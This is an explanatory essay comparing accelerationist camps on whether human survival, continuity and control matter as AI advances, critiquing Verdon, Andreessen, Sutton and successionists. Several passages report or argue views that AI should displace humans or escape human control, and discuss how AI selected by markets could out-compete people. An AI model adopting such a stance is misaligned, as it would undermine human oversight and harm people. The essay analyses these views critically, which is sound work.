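# How accelerationist camps differ on whether human survival matters

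## Accelerationism and three questions about humanity's future

Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological and economic change. Today it mostly concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Accelerationists want more capable systems sooner, and most oppose pausing or tightly regulating AI development. The idea appeared earlier in the philosophy of Nick Land, who saw capitalism as a form of intelligence in its own right, but the groups now arguing about AI took shape from 2022 on. They disagree about why technology should move faster, and in particular about whether humans need to survive the process.

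The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), defined accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), gave a narrower account, in which AI accelerationists think the greatest AI-related threat to human flourishing is that safety worries and overregulation will hold the technology back. This account fits Andreessen but leaves out people who want AI quickly because they think it will be better than humans. It is therefore safer to define accelerationism by the pace of development people want and to treat the future they want as a separate matter. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, separates the two in a three-by-three grid, which he discussed on the podcast London Futurists. One side lists the futures people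 might want as machines grow more capable, and the other lists the methods they favour for getting there.

### The four camps

According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in May 2022 with a post by an account called Beff Jezos, whose owner later admitted the post was partly a joke. The owner was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian quantum computing engineer. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement to do the most good, many of whose members work on AI safety. The founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* by Jezos and bayeslord, followed in July 2022 and used the physics of energy and entropy to argue for faster growth. Many supporters ignore the physics. The investor Nick Davidov told Io Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, that e/acc means curing the problems of progress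 with more progress. The founders' views on humanity are therefore poor evidence of what a given person with "e/acc" in an online profile believes.

Market techno-optimists hold that free markets and technology together produce nearly all human progress. Andreessen, who co-founded the investment firm a16z, published the fullest statement of the view, his manifesto, in October 2023. The firm still promotes it, and on 1 January 2026 reissued Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a recorded discussion of the text. The view overlaps with e/acc. Andreessen has publicly backed e/acc, and he borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" to describe markets and invention working together. But he immediately adds that the machine works for people, and the e/acc founders are much less definite about that.

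Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed d/acc in November 2023 in an essay called "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) reported as a response to Andreessen. The "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralised or differential. Buterin shares much of the enthusiasm for technology, but he wants people to selectively accelerate technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack without handing power to a central authority, such as faster vaccines and more secure software. He considers AI different from earlier inventions like the printing press because it could become a new kind of mind that overtakes the human one. He was still discussing human agency in May 2026, in a conversation with Sophia Dew and Binji Pande, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (2026).

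The fourth camp, the successionists, has no single founder. Its members think it would be good or right for AI to replace humans in shaping the future, even if humans do not survive the change. Land and the computer scientist Richard Sutton have both expressed versions of this view. Faggella developed it into a programme in an essay titled "A Worthy Successor", then brought it to an audience at invitation-only meetings that drew press attention from 2025. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* called the attendees "AI successionists". According to the WIRED report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, Faggella's stated aim for advanced AI is an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". Successionists may be willing to wait for a worthy successor, so they count as accelerationists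 only if they also want AI development to go faster.

### Survival, continuity and control

The prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, makes the argument more pressing. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Häggström explains why many researchers expect this to be hard. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so making a machine more intelligent does not make it kind. The usual illustration is an AI built to make paperclips that turns everything else, including people, into paperclips. In 2024 Häggström judged that nobody had yet presented a convincing plan for alignment.

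The e/acc founders do not oppose this work, despite their reputation. The New Atlantis quotes bayeslord calling "reliability engineering" valuable. But alignment cannot settle whether humans ought to survive. A system perfectly aligned with the wishes of someone who wanted humanity replaced would replace humanity.

Someone who asks whether human survival matters may be asking (1) whether *Homo sapiens* must go on living as a biological species, (2) whether something continuous with humanity must go on, or (3) whether humans must stay in control, with real power over what happens to them and to the world. Something is continuous with humanity if it grew out of humanity and keeps what mattered in it, whatever it is made of. In ordinary life nobody needs to separate these questions, because the three conditions have always occurred together, but with superintelligence some might occur without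 the others.

Suppose a superintelligent system runs the economy, the courts and the power grid, and eight billion people live long, healthy lives under it but cannot change anything it decides. Iain Banks's Culture novels describe something close to this. The species survives, along with much of what people care about, such as friendship and music, but humans have lost control. Buterin objects that people in such a world would be pets, however comfortable they were. Sutton, by contrast, argued at an event described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* that humans would act unethically if they treated powerful AI systems as slaves. On that view, keeping control over such systems could itself be wrong.

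Uploading would produce a different combination of answers to the three questions. Uploading a mind would mean copying the workings of a brain into software and running it on a computer. If everyone did this and the last human bodies then died, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct. But the uploaded minds would remember their childhoods, keep speaking Portuguese or Hindi, and perhaps run their own affairs. Someone who cares about continuity could be content with that, but only if they accept the disputed assumption that a running copy has experiences and is a continuation of the original person. Anyone who rejects that assumption would conclude that everyone had died and left only detailed recordings.

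Suppose that humans die out and leave behind an AI that has none of their memories, culture or values, but has experiences richer than any human's. Human survival, continuity and control have all ended, yet some successionists would say that, on balance, nothing of value has been lost. The astrophysicist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, appeared on Faggella's interview series, The Trajectory, in an episode titled with the view that if AIs are conscious, "we should step aside". According to the programme, Rees thinks wasting the chance to seed a more diverse future would be a greater tragedy than losing the species. This view depends heavily on the AIs being conscious, because if they feel nothing, there would be nobody in that future to enjoy anything.

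It is hard to say when an AI has no link to humanity. Current language models learn from human writing, so anything built on them has some human ancestry. That link may weaken, since Sutton, in *The future of AI*, expects later systems to learn from their own experience instead of from human data. Ancestry is also not enough for continuity. The paperclip maker has human makers too, but it preserves nothing they cared about. Continuity, as defined above, therefore requires both an origin in humanity and some preservation of what mattered in it. People who call AI "our children" usually establish the origin and assume the preservation.

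The three questions are not wholly independent either. Humans can only hold control if they exist, so a person who insists on human control is also insisting that humans, or at least recognisable continuations of them, survive. But a person can insist on survival without insisting on control, since people can survive for a very long time with no power at all.

### Predicting replacement and approving of it

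The claim that AI will replace humans is a prediction, while the claim that this would be fine is a value judgement. Accelerationist writing often slides from the first to the second, as Sutton's short abstract for *The future of AI* does in a single sentence. On one way of looking at AI, he writes, it is the universe's "inevitable next big step", and if so people should welcome it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But the step could be inevitable without being something to welcome, just as people regard their own deaths as inevitable and mostly do not embrace them. The prediction also doesn't imply that humans will disappear, because the universe's next step could arrive without the previous one ending. Approval requires a separate value judgement, which Sutton made in a talk reported by NUS News, the news site of the National University of Singapore, when he called the outcome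 an "unalloyed good".

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch made the same distinction when he told Dodds that humanity faces an extinction threat from AI and that many people in e/acc "either don't believe that, or think that it's okay". Both groups will oppose a pause in AI development. Better evidence of danger should sway those who doubt the threat, but it gives those who accept extinction no reason to change their minds. Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer and e/acc supporter, described the outcome to Dodds in a third way, saying that the replacement of biological humans by machines would be evolution and not extinction. But it could be both, since species have often died out while others took their place. Calling the result evolution expresses approval without giving a reason for it.

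The gap matters just as much for optimists. Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* makes the factual claim that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people", like any other technology. Someone who is sure that AI cannot take control has no need to say whether it would be acceptable if it did, so Andreessen's confidence doesn't show what he values. The evidence for his values is in other passages, such as his hope in the manifesto for a human population of 50 billion or more.

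### The species and the people now alive

"Humanity" can mean the species or the people who currently belong to it, and someone can care about one without the other. If everyone alive today lived a full life and nobody had children, *Homo sapiens* would go extinct without anyone being killed. If an AI killed everyone and later raised a new population from frozen embryos, the species would continue. Most people would find the second scenario far worse, which suggests that much apparent concern about the species is concern about particular people.

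Some thinkers give most weight to neither. Longtermists hold that the effects of present actions on the distant future matter enormously because so many lives might be lived there. Alexander Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that 10^29 potential lives are wasted every second that nobody is settling the Virgo Supercluster with computer-generated minds. Thomas objects that numbers like this make wars and genocides seem insignificant. They are also an awkward basis for defending humanity, because if the value lies in the quantity of future minds, those minds need not be human.

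Häggström has used longtermist arguments and still thinks they are valid, but in public debate he now prefers the plainer argument that everyone alive, and everyone they love, could be dead within years. Andreessen also appeals to the interests of people alive today. He argues that slowing AI will cause deaths, since AI could prevent deaths from car crashes and pandemics, and he calls such avoidable deaths "a form of murder". The two men start from nearly the same value but reach opposite policies. On this point, they disagree about how likely AI is to kill far more people than it saves.

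### Transhumanism and posthumanism

Transhumanists hope to become something greater by using technology to change human beings radically, for instance by ending ageing or extending the mind. They want to keep some continuity with the people who began the process. Posthumanism, in the sense that matters for this debate, is the view that the future may rightly belong to beings that are no longer human. A posthumanist can accept such a future even if no present human becomes one of those greater beings.

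Writers use these terms inconsistently. Thomas uses "transhumanism" broadly, for visions of radically enhancing human and posthuman capacities. The e/acc founders distinguish their movement from transhumanism by saying that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". A substrate is the material a mind runs on, such as neurons or silicon. Yet one sympathiser, in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, sees e/acc as a return to what the extropians, an earlier transhumanist group, discussed on their mailing lists, including mind uploading. Academics also use "posthumanism" for something quite different. Critical posthumanists, with whom Thomas sides, reject the idea that humans stand above the rest of nature and stress our dependence on other species and the environment. They generally oppose building superintelligent successors.

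The table below is a first sketch of where the four camps stand, based largely on their founding texts, and later sections test it. The entries on continuity are the least certain. Buterin's first answer also needs careful reading, because he treats uploading as a possible late stage in joining human minds with machines, and humanity would then survive in a sense that does not require human bodies.

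| Camp | Must *Homo sapiens* go on living? | Must something continuous with humanity go on? | Must humans stay in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| e/acc founders | No firm commitment | Unclear; intelligence and consciousness must spread | No firm commitment; they distrust central control |
| Market techno-optimists | Yes, and in greater numbers | Yes, taken for granted | Yes, and they expect it to happen |
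| d/acc | Yes, with room for uploading | Yes | Yes; this is the main concern |
| Successionists | No | Disputed among them | No, once a worthy successor exists |

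## What the founders of effective accelerationism say about humanity

Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, and bayeslord wrote the founding text of e/acc as a list of short notes. In Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Verdon recalled writing it in his last two weeks of holiday before starting Extropic, a company that designs computer chips for AI. The list starts with the physics of living things and ends with an attack on people who want to slow AI down. It contains no direct statement on whether humans should survive, so readers have to infer the founders' view from its argument.

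### From heat to capitalism

Living things need free energy, which is energy that can do useful work, such as the energy in food or sunlight. They use it to maintain their structure and give off heat, which raises the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of their surroundings. The physicist Jeremy England proposed that matter with a steady supply of outside energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb and dissipate that energy well, a process he calls dissipative adaptation. Jezos and bayeslord believe life began this way, and they infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy.

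They then apply the idea to larger and larger things. Evolution becomes a special case, because many copies of an organism burn more energy than one. Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, because an animal that notices patterns can find resources without waiting for its descendants to evolve. Consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that consist of many minds and compete inside a larger organism, civilisation. Because capitalism moves resources towards the meta-organisms that are useful to civilisation, the founders call it a form of intelligence, as does Nick Land.

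The word "exponentially" comes from a real theorem, the Crooks fluctuation relation. Suppose someone pulls open a single folded molecule in water at temperature T, and then runs the same procedure backwards. The relation is:

P(W) / P′(−W) = exp[(W − ΔF) / kT]

P(W) is the probability that the pulling takes work W, and P′(−W) is the probability that the reverse procedure gives that work back. ΔF is the free energy difference between the closed and open molecule, and k is Boltzmann's constant. W − ΔF is the work lost as heat. If the loss is 20 times kT, P(W) is about 485 million times P′(−W).

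The theorem proves that processes which dissipate a lot of energy are very hard to undo. But it compares a process with its reversal, while the founders need a comparison between two different futures. The more dissipative future isn't always the likelier one, because likelihood also depends on how easily matter can reach each. A diamond would release energy by turning into graphite, but at room temperature the barrier between the two is so high that it stays a diamond. England's hypothesis about when dissipative forms prevail is about driven matter, and extending it to companies and states is an analogy.

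The second theorem matters more for the founders' politics. Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection relates the speed at which a population becomes fitter to how much its members differ. In its simplest form:

Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄

Fitness, w, is the number of copies a member leaves in the next generation, w̄ is the average fitness, and Var(w) is the variance in fitness that members pass on to their offspring. If three firms of equal size grow at 0, 5 and 10 per cent a year, their average growth starts at 5 per cent and rises to about 5.16 per cent a year later, because the faster firms then make up more of the total. If all three grew at 5 per cent, the average would stay the same. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that a society should keep as much variety as it can and let markets select from it. They think regulators suppress variety because a uniform society is easier to control,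 and that this slows progress.

Fisher's theorem is narrower than this. It covers only the part of the change that selection causes while the surroundings stay the same, and fitness means only leaving copies, so a virus that spreads faster is fitter. Selection also uses up the variety it works on. After enough years the 10 per cent firm is nearly the whole economy, and the average stops rising. For the average to keep rising, something has to supply new variety, and whether free markets do this better than regulated ones is a question for economics.

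### Where a tendency becomes a duty

Partway through the list, Jezos and bayeslord move from describing what the universe does to saying what people should do. They write that one goal of e/acc is to acknowledge the adaptive principle and "help its acceleration", and later that e/acc "aims to follow the 'will of the universe'". None of the physics supports this step. Sutton makes the same move from prediction to approval. A reader commenting on the post made the point with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that the nutrients in her body return to the soil.

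The founders also switch from "entropy" to "utility" partway through their argument. In the opening steps, matter converts free energy to entropy, but by the time they reach the will of the universe, civilisations are converting it to utility. People want utility, while hardly anyone wants entropy for its own sake, but utility isn't a quantity in thermodynamics. The duty sounds attractive because the founders have added a value to the argument, although they present it as something they found in the physics.

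Verdon has since given a better version of the argument. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, he said that because "we cherish this beautiful state of matter we're in", people should feel a responsibility to scale it up and so preserve it. The options, he said, "are to grow or die". This version avoids the gap between "is" and "ought" because it begins with a value, the preciousness of life and consciousness, and uses physics only to choose the means. It has two other weaknesses. It depends on the factual claim that whatever stops growing will die, and "this state of matter" could mean either people or anything alive and intelligent.

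By 2026 he was again trying to derive values from physics. He told Manifold that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of an organism's chance of persisting, and that ethics should measure persistence directly. When people ask why he wants to maximise suffering, he replies that from the standpoint of physics suffering is "not even an objective thing". He would rather judge a civilisation by how much free energy it captures, using the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by their energy use. But being able to measure a quantity doesn't make more of it worth having. Even if pain evolved as a warning, as it probably did, that doesn't settle whether it matters, since it still hurts a dying patient who can do nothing about the danger.

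Verdon's criteria on Manifold answer the objection that if burning energy is good, a forest fire would seem to be good as well. He comes close to inviting that comparison when he describes life to Fridman as "a sort of fire that seeks out free energy". The criteria are how sophisticated a life form is, how much energy it uses to maintain its state and how long it lasts, and a fire that burns out in a week does badly on all of them. But an AI that turned the galaxy into paperclips would do very well, because it would be sophisticated, would repair itself, and would capture the output of billions of stars for as long as they shone. To rule it out, Verdon needs some reason to think that the winners of the competition will be minds whose existence is worth something.

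### No allegiance to biology

The 2022 text does offer such a reason, but only after the founders have given up any special attachment to human bodies. They write that parts of e/acc "(e.g. Beff)" consider themselves post-humanists. They argue that most free energy lies outside the solar system, and that for consciousness to spread to the stars it "will have to be transduced to non-biological substrates". They recommend working directly on the technology for this. The argument doesn't require humans to die, since silicon minds could leave while people stayed on Earth. But someone who accepts it has one less reason to object if people did die out.

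The founders also try to weaken the objection by calling it "awfully anthropocentric" to treat transhumanism as the only moral path, and by predicting that future generations will see such views as we now see geocentrism. The comparison fails because geocentrism was a mistaken belief about where the Earth is, which astronomers refuted by observation, while caring about people above all isn't a belief about where anything is. People who learned that the Earth goes round the Sun went on caring about the Earth, and doing so involved no mistake about astronomy.

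Verdon gave Fridman a more defensible version of the comparison. He said human intelligence is one point in a very large space of possible intelligences, so engineers shouldn't model everything they build on the brain. This factual claim is probably right. Verdon had worked on quantum machine learning, which deals with systems that he says no biological brain could represent efficiently. He added that giving up geocentrism led to satellites that warn us about solar flares. Those warnings benefit humans, and this version doesn't imply that humans matter less than they thought.

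The founders' other argument is that our own form of intelligence would never have emerged if every species before us had feared "evolutionary forks from itself". This is true, but it is an argument from the descendants' point of view. An earlier species that could choose would have had no obvious reason to accept extinction for our benefit. A fork also doesn't require extinction. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor and both are still alive, although living alongside humans has harmed chimpanzees.

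The founders expect worthwhile successors because they expect those successors to be conscious. They write that there is "no need to worry about creating 'zombie' forms of higher intelligence", meaning systems that act intelligently but feel nothing, because they think zombies will be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage against conscious minds. If they are right, competition guarantees that whoever inherits the universe will at least have experiences. Their argument, like Rees's case for stepping aside, depends heavily on the successors being conscious.

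They give no evidence for it. Evolution produced conscious animals, so consciousness presumably helps with something. But it may only have been the route open to nervous systems, and machines might manage without it, as aeroplanes fly without flapping. If experience uses energy and adds nothing to performance, competition would tend to remove it. In 2026 Verdon told Manifold that whether machines are conscious was about to become a serious debate, but under the measure of progress he proposed there, a civilisation without consciousness would get the same score as a conscious one that used the same amount of energy.

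Other accounts of the early movement also emphasise consciousness in general. Studio Dirt summarised the early texts as an attempt to ensure the survival of human consciousness and of "whatever consciousness might come" after it. The Wikipedia entry *Effective accelerationism* says the founders hope to create "unthinkable next-generation lifeforms", a phrase it credits to a December 2023 article by the journalist Kevin Roose. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) went much further. It argued that the aim of e/acc, if one takes human-level AI seriously, is to speed up "the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines", but that most of the movement uses AI as a political totem and hasn't thought that far. Studio Dirt's reading is closer to the text. The founders' aims lead to extinction only if uncontrolled AI would kill people or crowd them out, and the founders don't believe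 it would.

bayeslord's interests were different from Verdon's. The main evidence is diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a rough transcript of an online conversation that included Andreessen. There bayeslord traced the movement partly to alarm at a 2019 paper by Nick Bostrom on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", and paraphrased it, loosely, as a call for global surveillance, predictive policing and world government. "I just don't want to live in a panopticon," bayeslord said. The cosmic side of the conversation came from Verdon, who described his own bent as "posthumanist/transhumanist" and so didn't keep to the contrast that the notes draw between e/acc and transhumanism. bayeslord talked mostly about who would hold power over whom, which is a worry about living people.

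bayeslord also said that the founders had, without intending to, made their ideas hard to pin down. They were too busy to write long rebuttals, so they put out the principles and let sympathetic readers fill in the rest. This gave critics less to attack and helped the idea spread. It may also be why supporters who want machines to replace us and supporters who just want a startup can read the same page and feel that it speaks for them.

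### The 2023 interview

When Fridman asked whether he worried that AI would replace humans, Verdon conceded that "we may dilute ourselves" and that many workers might be AIs. But he thought humans would most likely augment themselves with AI, as they already do with their phones, and live alongside other AIs that have no biological anchor. He expected trade to keep the two sides aligned, arguing that companies are already large intelligences made up of people and machines, and that economic exchange keeps them working to each other's advantage.

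He also argued for growth on the grounds that a larger civilisation can support more humans, and said that "out of responsibility to those humans" we should make the grander future happen. This argument is very close to longtermism, and it fits poorly with the 2022 text, where the reason to grow was that the universe tends that way.

Fridman then raised an argument by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher. Hendrycks agrees with Verdon that AI development is an evolutionary process, but thinks this is bad news because natural selection will favour AIs over humans. Verdon replied that for now people run only the AIs that are useful to them, so the market selects for helpfulness, much as our ancestors turned wolves into dogs. He added that he wasn't convinced that AIs on their own would out-compete humans and AIs working together.

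People could breed friendly dogs because they controlled the food and decided which animals had puppies. A market selects AI in a similar way as long as humans do most of the buying and can tell what they are getting. Once firms run by AI buy mainly from each other, the market will favor AI that is useful to those firms. Verdon told Fridman in the same conversation that the world will settle on whatever arrangement of matter produces the most growth. If so, humans will remain part of that arrangement only while they add more to growth than they take away, and he gave no reason to think that they always will.

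When Fridman asked Verdon to estimate the probability that AI kills most or all humans, Verdon refused. He said that evolution has made people dwell on frightening futures, and that civilisation is chaotic, so a small uncertainty now becomes an enormous one later. But earlier in the interview he had said that according to the laws of physics the future will be "better and grander statistically". He could defend holding both views by pointing out that a physicist can predict the temperature of a gas without being able to track a single molecule. Even so, a reliable trend towards greater energy use would not answer Fridman's question, because humans might not be part of the future that uses the energy.

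### "Accelerate or die"

Hsu is sympathetic to Verdon, but he pressed him harder than Fridman had on whether human survival matters. He asked what Verdon would say to someone "wedded to this ape body", for whom nothing could compensate for the disappearance of humans. Verdon said on Manifold that he understood the feeling. In his account, evolution made us want our genes and ideas to last, because creatures without that bias left no descendants. But he thought people should step out of the game and look at the whole of it. He wants a "substrate-agnostic" morality, and he asks how to align human culture with "persistence of machines" as well as how to align machines with human wishes.

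An evolutionary explanation of our loyalty to humanity applies equally to everything else we care about. If selection gave us that loyalty, it also gave us the wish for survival and growth on which Verdon builds his ethics, so he can't discount the loyalty because it evolved and still rely on the wish. If wanting humans to go on existing is a bias for that reason, so is wanting civilisation to spread across the galaxy.

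Verdon then described four futures, all of which he expects to happen. People who stay as they are will slowly lose fitness and die out. Others will change their biology quickly, perhaps with AI guiding the genetics. Some will merge with machines through wearables or implants, and there will also be pure machines with no tie to humans. He says he is "at peace" with this because nobody can stop it. He still wants people to avoid causing unnecessary suffering along the way, which is odd given his doubts about whether suffering is objective.

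Verdon describes continuity with humanity in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. A future has high mutual information with you if someone could learn a lot about you from it. In his account, those who never change go extinct, while those who change very fast lose mutual information with what they were. This standard is easy to meet, since both having children and coining a popular slogan would count. Verdon says that he would upload his mind if he could, but that he doesn't need to live forever because he has left "bits of information behind" in culture and technology. Many people take similar comfort about their own deaths, but this seems too weak as an account of what it would take for humanity to survive. Information about people can outlast them, as Latin texts have outlasted the Romans.

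Hsu returned to the point, saying that the doomers would veto any future in which "the little ape-like thing" goes away. Verdon answered that his message had always been to accelerate or die. In his view, people who embrace technology tie their genes and ideas to things that will do well, and people who hide in bunkers drop out of the gene pool. This argument has some merit when applied to rival groups of people. If half the world stopped developing AI and the other half continued, the second half would probably become dominant. But humanity as a whole can't stay ahead of its machines by building better ones sooner. Acceleration could help one country against another and still leave both weaker relative to AI.

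Verdon argues that AI would speed humans up as well. Human brains run on about 20 watts, and he thinks biology is "totally underexplored". He is enthusiastic about selecting and editing genes for intelligence and long life. His example is Mars, where settlers could either have enormous numbers of children and let most of them suffer and die until a few were suited to the lower gravity, or engineer the right changes in advance. He doesn't seem to mind whether the resulting Martians would be recognisably human. He tells people who feel powerless about AI that if they believe in the biological substrate, they should "accelerate it". The 2022 notes contained nothing this warm about biology.

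### Whether Verdon changed his mind

Verdon's statements about humanity have changed mainly in emphasis. He compared human-centred thinking to geocentrism in 2022, 2023 and 2026. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) introduced him with a post from the Jezos account announcing "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". In 2023 he added a forecast that humans will augment themselves, which the notes had never ruled out. He has not made human survival a condition of a good future in any of these statements. His emphasis has shifted over the years from consciousness to intelligence, and in 2026 he called more intelligence for a civilisation "the ultimate good".

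A sceptic might attribute the softer tone to publicity. Forbes revealed Verdon's identity shortly before the Fridman interview, and from then on he was speaking for a company with investors. He told Manifold that Beff Jezos was an "instrumental character" whom he used to take the extreme opposite position to AI safety and so pull opinion towards the middle. This is a good reason not to take individual posts from the account too literally, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the founding text, which he describes as a serious attempt to write down his philosophy. He also made his most detached remarks about human survival in 2026, in a long interview where he had time to explain himself.

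The better explanation is that Verdon holds two views. When he talks about politics, he wants people to live longer and own their own computers, and he says he would rather die than live under a totalitarian state run with AI. When he talks about the cosmos, he wants energy and intelligence to grow, whoever has them. He expects the same policies to serve both views, so he rarely has to choose between them. When Hsu asked about a case in which they conflict, Verdon answered from the second view. He hopes humans will be there and expects some version of them will be, but he doesn't think the project fails if they aren't.

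### The policies

The founders base their policies on Fisher's theorem and a fear of concentrated power, and very little on thermodynamics. Many people who insist on human survival could support these policies. In the 2023 conversation on diyhpl.us, bayeslord called proposals to license AI training or large amounts of computing power a "massive risk for the acceleration". Anyone who controls the supply of chips controls the whole field, because chips are so hard to make.

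bayeslord also offered a safety argument for releasing models openly. If a few restricted systems are far more capable than everything around them, a criminal has a lot to gain from building or stealing one. If capable systems are everywhere, the rest of society has adapted and the advantage disappears. bayeslord called this "alpha dissipation", after the traders' word for an edge over the market. The argument works if defenders adapt at least as quickly as attackers do. That is plausible for software, where the owner of a program can use the same AI to find and fix its faults, and much less so for engineered diseases, since releasing a virus takes one person and vaccinating a population takes months.

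In December 2023, Verdon was less hostile to safety measures than his reputation suggests. Before Fridman read him four recommendations from a report by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, Verdon had already said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. Liability could not be enforced after human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. He expected independent auditors to appear without a law, because customers would want proof that a product is reliable. He rejected a rule that a third of AI research budgets should go to safety, and thought firms would spend whatever the market required. He most opposed an alliance between the large AI companies and the government, and asked for a "separation of AI and state".

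By 2026 he wanted constitutional protection too. He told Manifold that the American right to free speech should extend to "synthetic speech", and that there should be a Second Amendment for computing power, so that citizens could own AI as they can own guns. He wants a smaller gap between individuals and large institutions, though he doesn't think everybody needs a supercomputer in the basement. He cited Anthropic's dispute with the US administration as a warning. In his account, the company had concentrated so much capability in one model that it lost control over how others used it.

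He has changed his mind about regulation, at least in principle. He said he used to favour "pure decentralization" but now thinks some balance is necessary. He argues that because very little information reaches the top of a large system, the top should send down only a few simple instructions, as a central bank does when it sets an interest rate. Some AI regulation might fit that description, but he thinks no current proposal does, and for now he prefers none until people work out how the technology "truly works". Supporters of a pause also say that people don't yet understand the technology, but they conclude that development should wait.

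Verdon opposes a pause partly because he thinks China would secretly carry on and that enforcing a pause would take a world government, which would attract the people who shouldn't run it. Hsu suggested that Verdon's opponents would accept nearly all the variety he wants if they could remove the small chance of it going very badly for humans. Verdon said "you can't make that trade", because the rare disasters and the rare breakthroughs come from the same willingness to experiment. That is often true of startups, where investors in a failed firm lose their money and everyone else learns from the mistake. Fisher's theorem also describes a process in which the failures drop out and the rest carry on. An experiment that killed everyone would leave nobody to carry on, so neither the theorem nor the record of startups is much of a guide to whether people should run it.

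## Market techno-optimists and AI as a tool that serves people

Marc Andreessen explained in two essays why he is sure that people will stay in control of AI. His firm, a16z, published the first, *Why AI Will Save the World*, on its website in June 2023. He wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023). The second, his manifesto of October 2023, makes AI one part of a larger argument about markets and growth.

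### Code that people own

In the June essay, Andreessen discusses five dangers people associate with AI: that it will kill us all, ruin society, take all the jobs, make inequality far worse, or help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last. He calls the first a "category error", meaning that it mistakes AI for a different kind of thing. He argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution prepared them for it, while AI is mathematics and code, running on computers that people build, own and control. In his view, AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

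Andreessen's argument combines two claims, that AI doesn't want anything and that people control it. The second doesn't follow from the first, since a car whose brakes have failed doesn't want anything either, but its driver can't control it. Andreessen's conclusion depends on people controlling AI, but most of what he says supports the claim that AI doesn't want anything.

The claim about motives has problems too. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another investment firm, nominated his sentence about AI not wanting anything for a prize for fitting the most questionable assumptions into a short space. The weakest step is from "not alive" to "no goals". A chess program isn't alive, but it will sacrifice its queen to force checkmate and will block whatever its opponent tries. The opponent loses whether or not the program wants to win. People who worry about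 dangerous AI mostly use "goal" to mean only that a system picks actions that lead to a certain result, and picks different ones when something gets in the way. Evolution can produce such systems, and so can training, in which engineers repeatedly adjust a network towards higher scores.

Andreessen also complains that people worried about AI offer no testable hypothesis and can't say how we would know if danger were near. That was a fair complaint in 2023. But he doesn't say what would change his own mind either, and he declares in his manifesto that humans "will always be the masters of technology".

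Much of the rest of his case is about the people who worry about AI. He uses an economists' story about Prohibition, in which Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on moral grounds and bootleggers wanted the ban because they could profit from it. He argues that the bootleggers usually win, and points to the banking reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, after which the biggest banks grew bigger. He counts paid AI safety researchers among the bootleggers and compares the movement to an apocalyptic cult. His warning about large companies capturing their regulators is reasonable, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is safe, because a rule that enriches Google could also prevent a disaster.

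One passage fits badly with Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster. Arguing against restrictions on what chatbots may say, he writes that AI is "highly likely to be the control layer for everything in the world", and that how it may operate could matter more than anything ever has. If so, a serious fault in it could do as much harm as malice. But the danger he has in mind is that a small group of people will write the rules for everyone else. His final and greatest fear, that China will dominate AI and use it to control populations, is also about some humans ruling others. Both fears are consistent with his view that AI is only a tool, because the main question is then who controls it.

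### A market that works for its customers

The manifesto's claim that the "techno-capital machine" works for people rests on an economic argument. Competition pushes prices down, so buyers gain. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture about 2 per cent of the value it produces, while the rest goes to society. Andreessen expects the owners of AI to sell it to all eight billion people out of greed, since that is the biggest market.

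He also believes that humans will always have work, however good machines become, because of David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system can write 100 legal briefs or 100 lesson plans in an hour, and a teacher can write one brief or four lesson plans. The AI is better at both. But in the time it takes to write one lesson plan, the AI could write one brief, while the teacher could write only a quarter of one. So total output is higher if the teacher writes lesson plans and leaves the briefs to the AI.

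Ricardo's principle is sound, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. If anyone can rent as much of the AI as they like for a dollar an hour, a lesson plan can't sell for more than a cent, and the teacher earns at most four cents an hour. Andreessen would reply that prices will collapse too, until physical goods are "as cheap as pencils". That may be true of things machines can make without limit, but food and housing need land and energy. AI uses these too, so its owners could outbid the teacher for them. Farm horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor arrived, but farmers stopped keeping most of them because their work no longer covered the cost of their feed.

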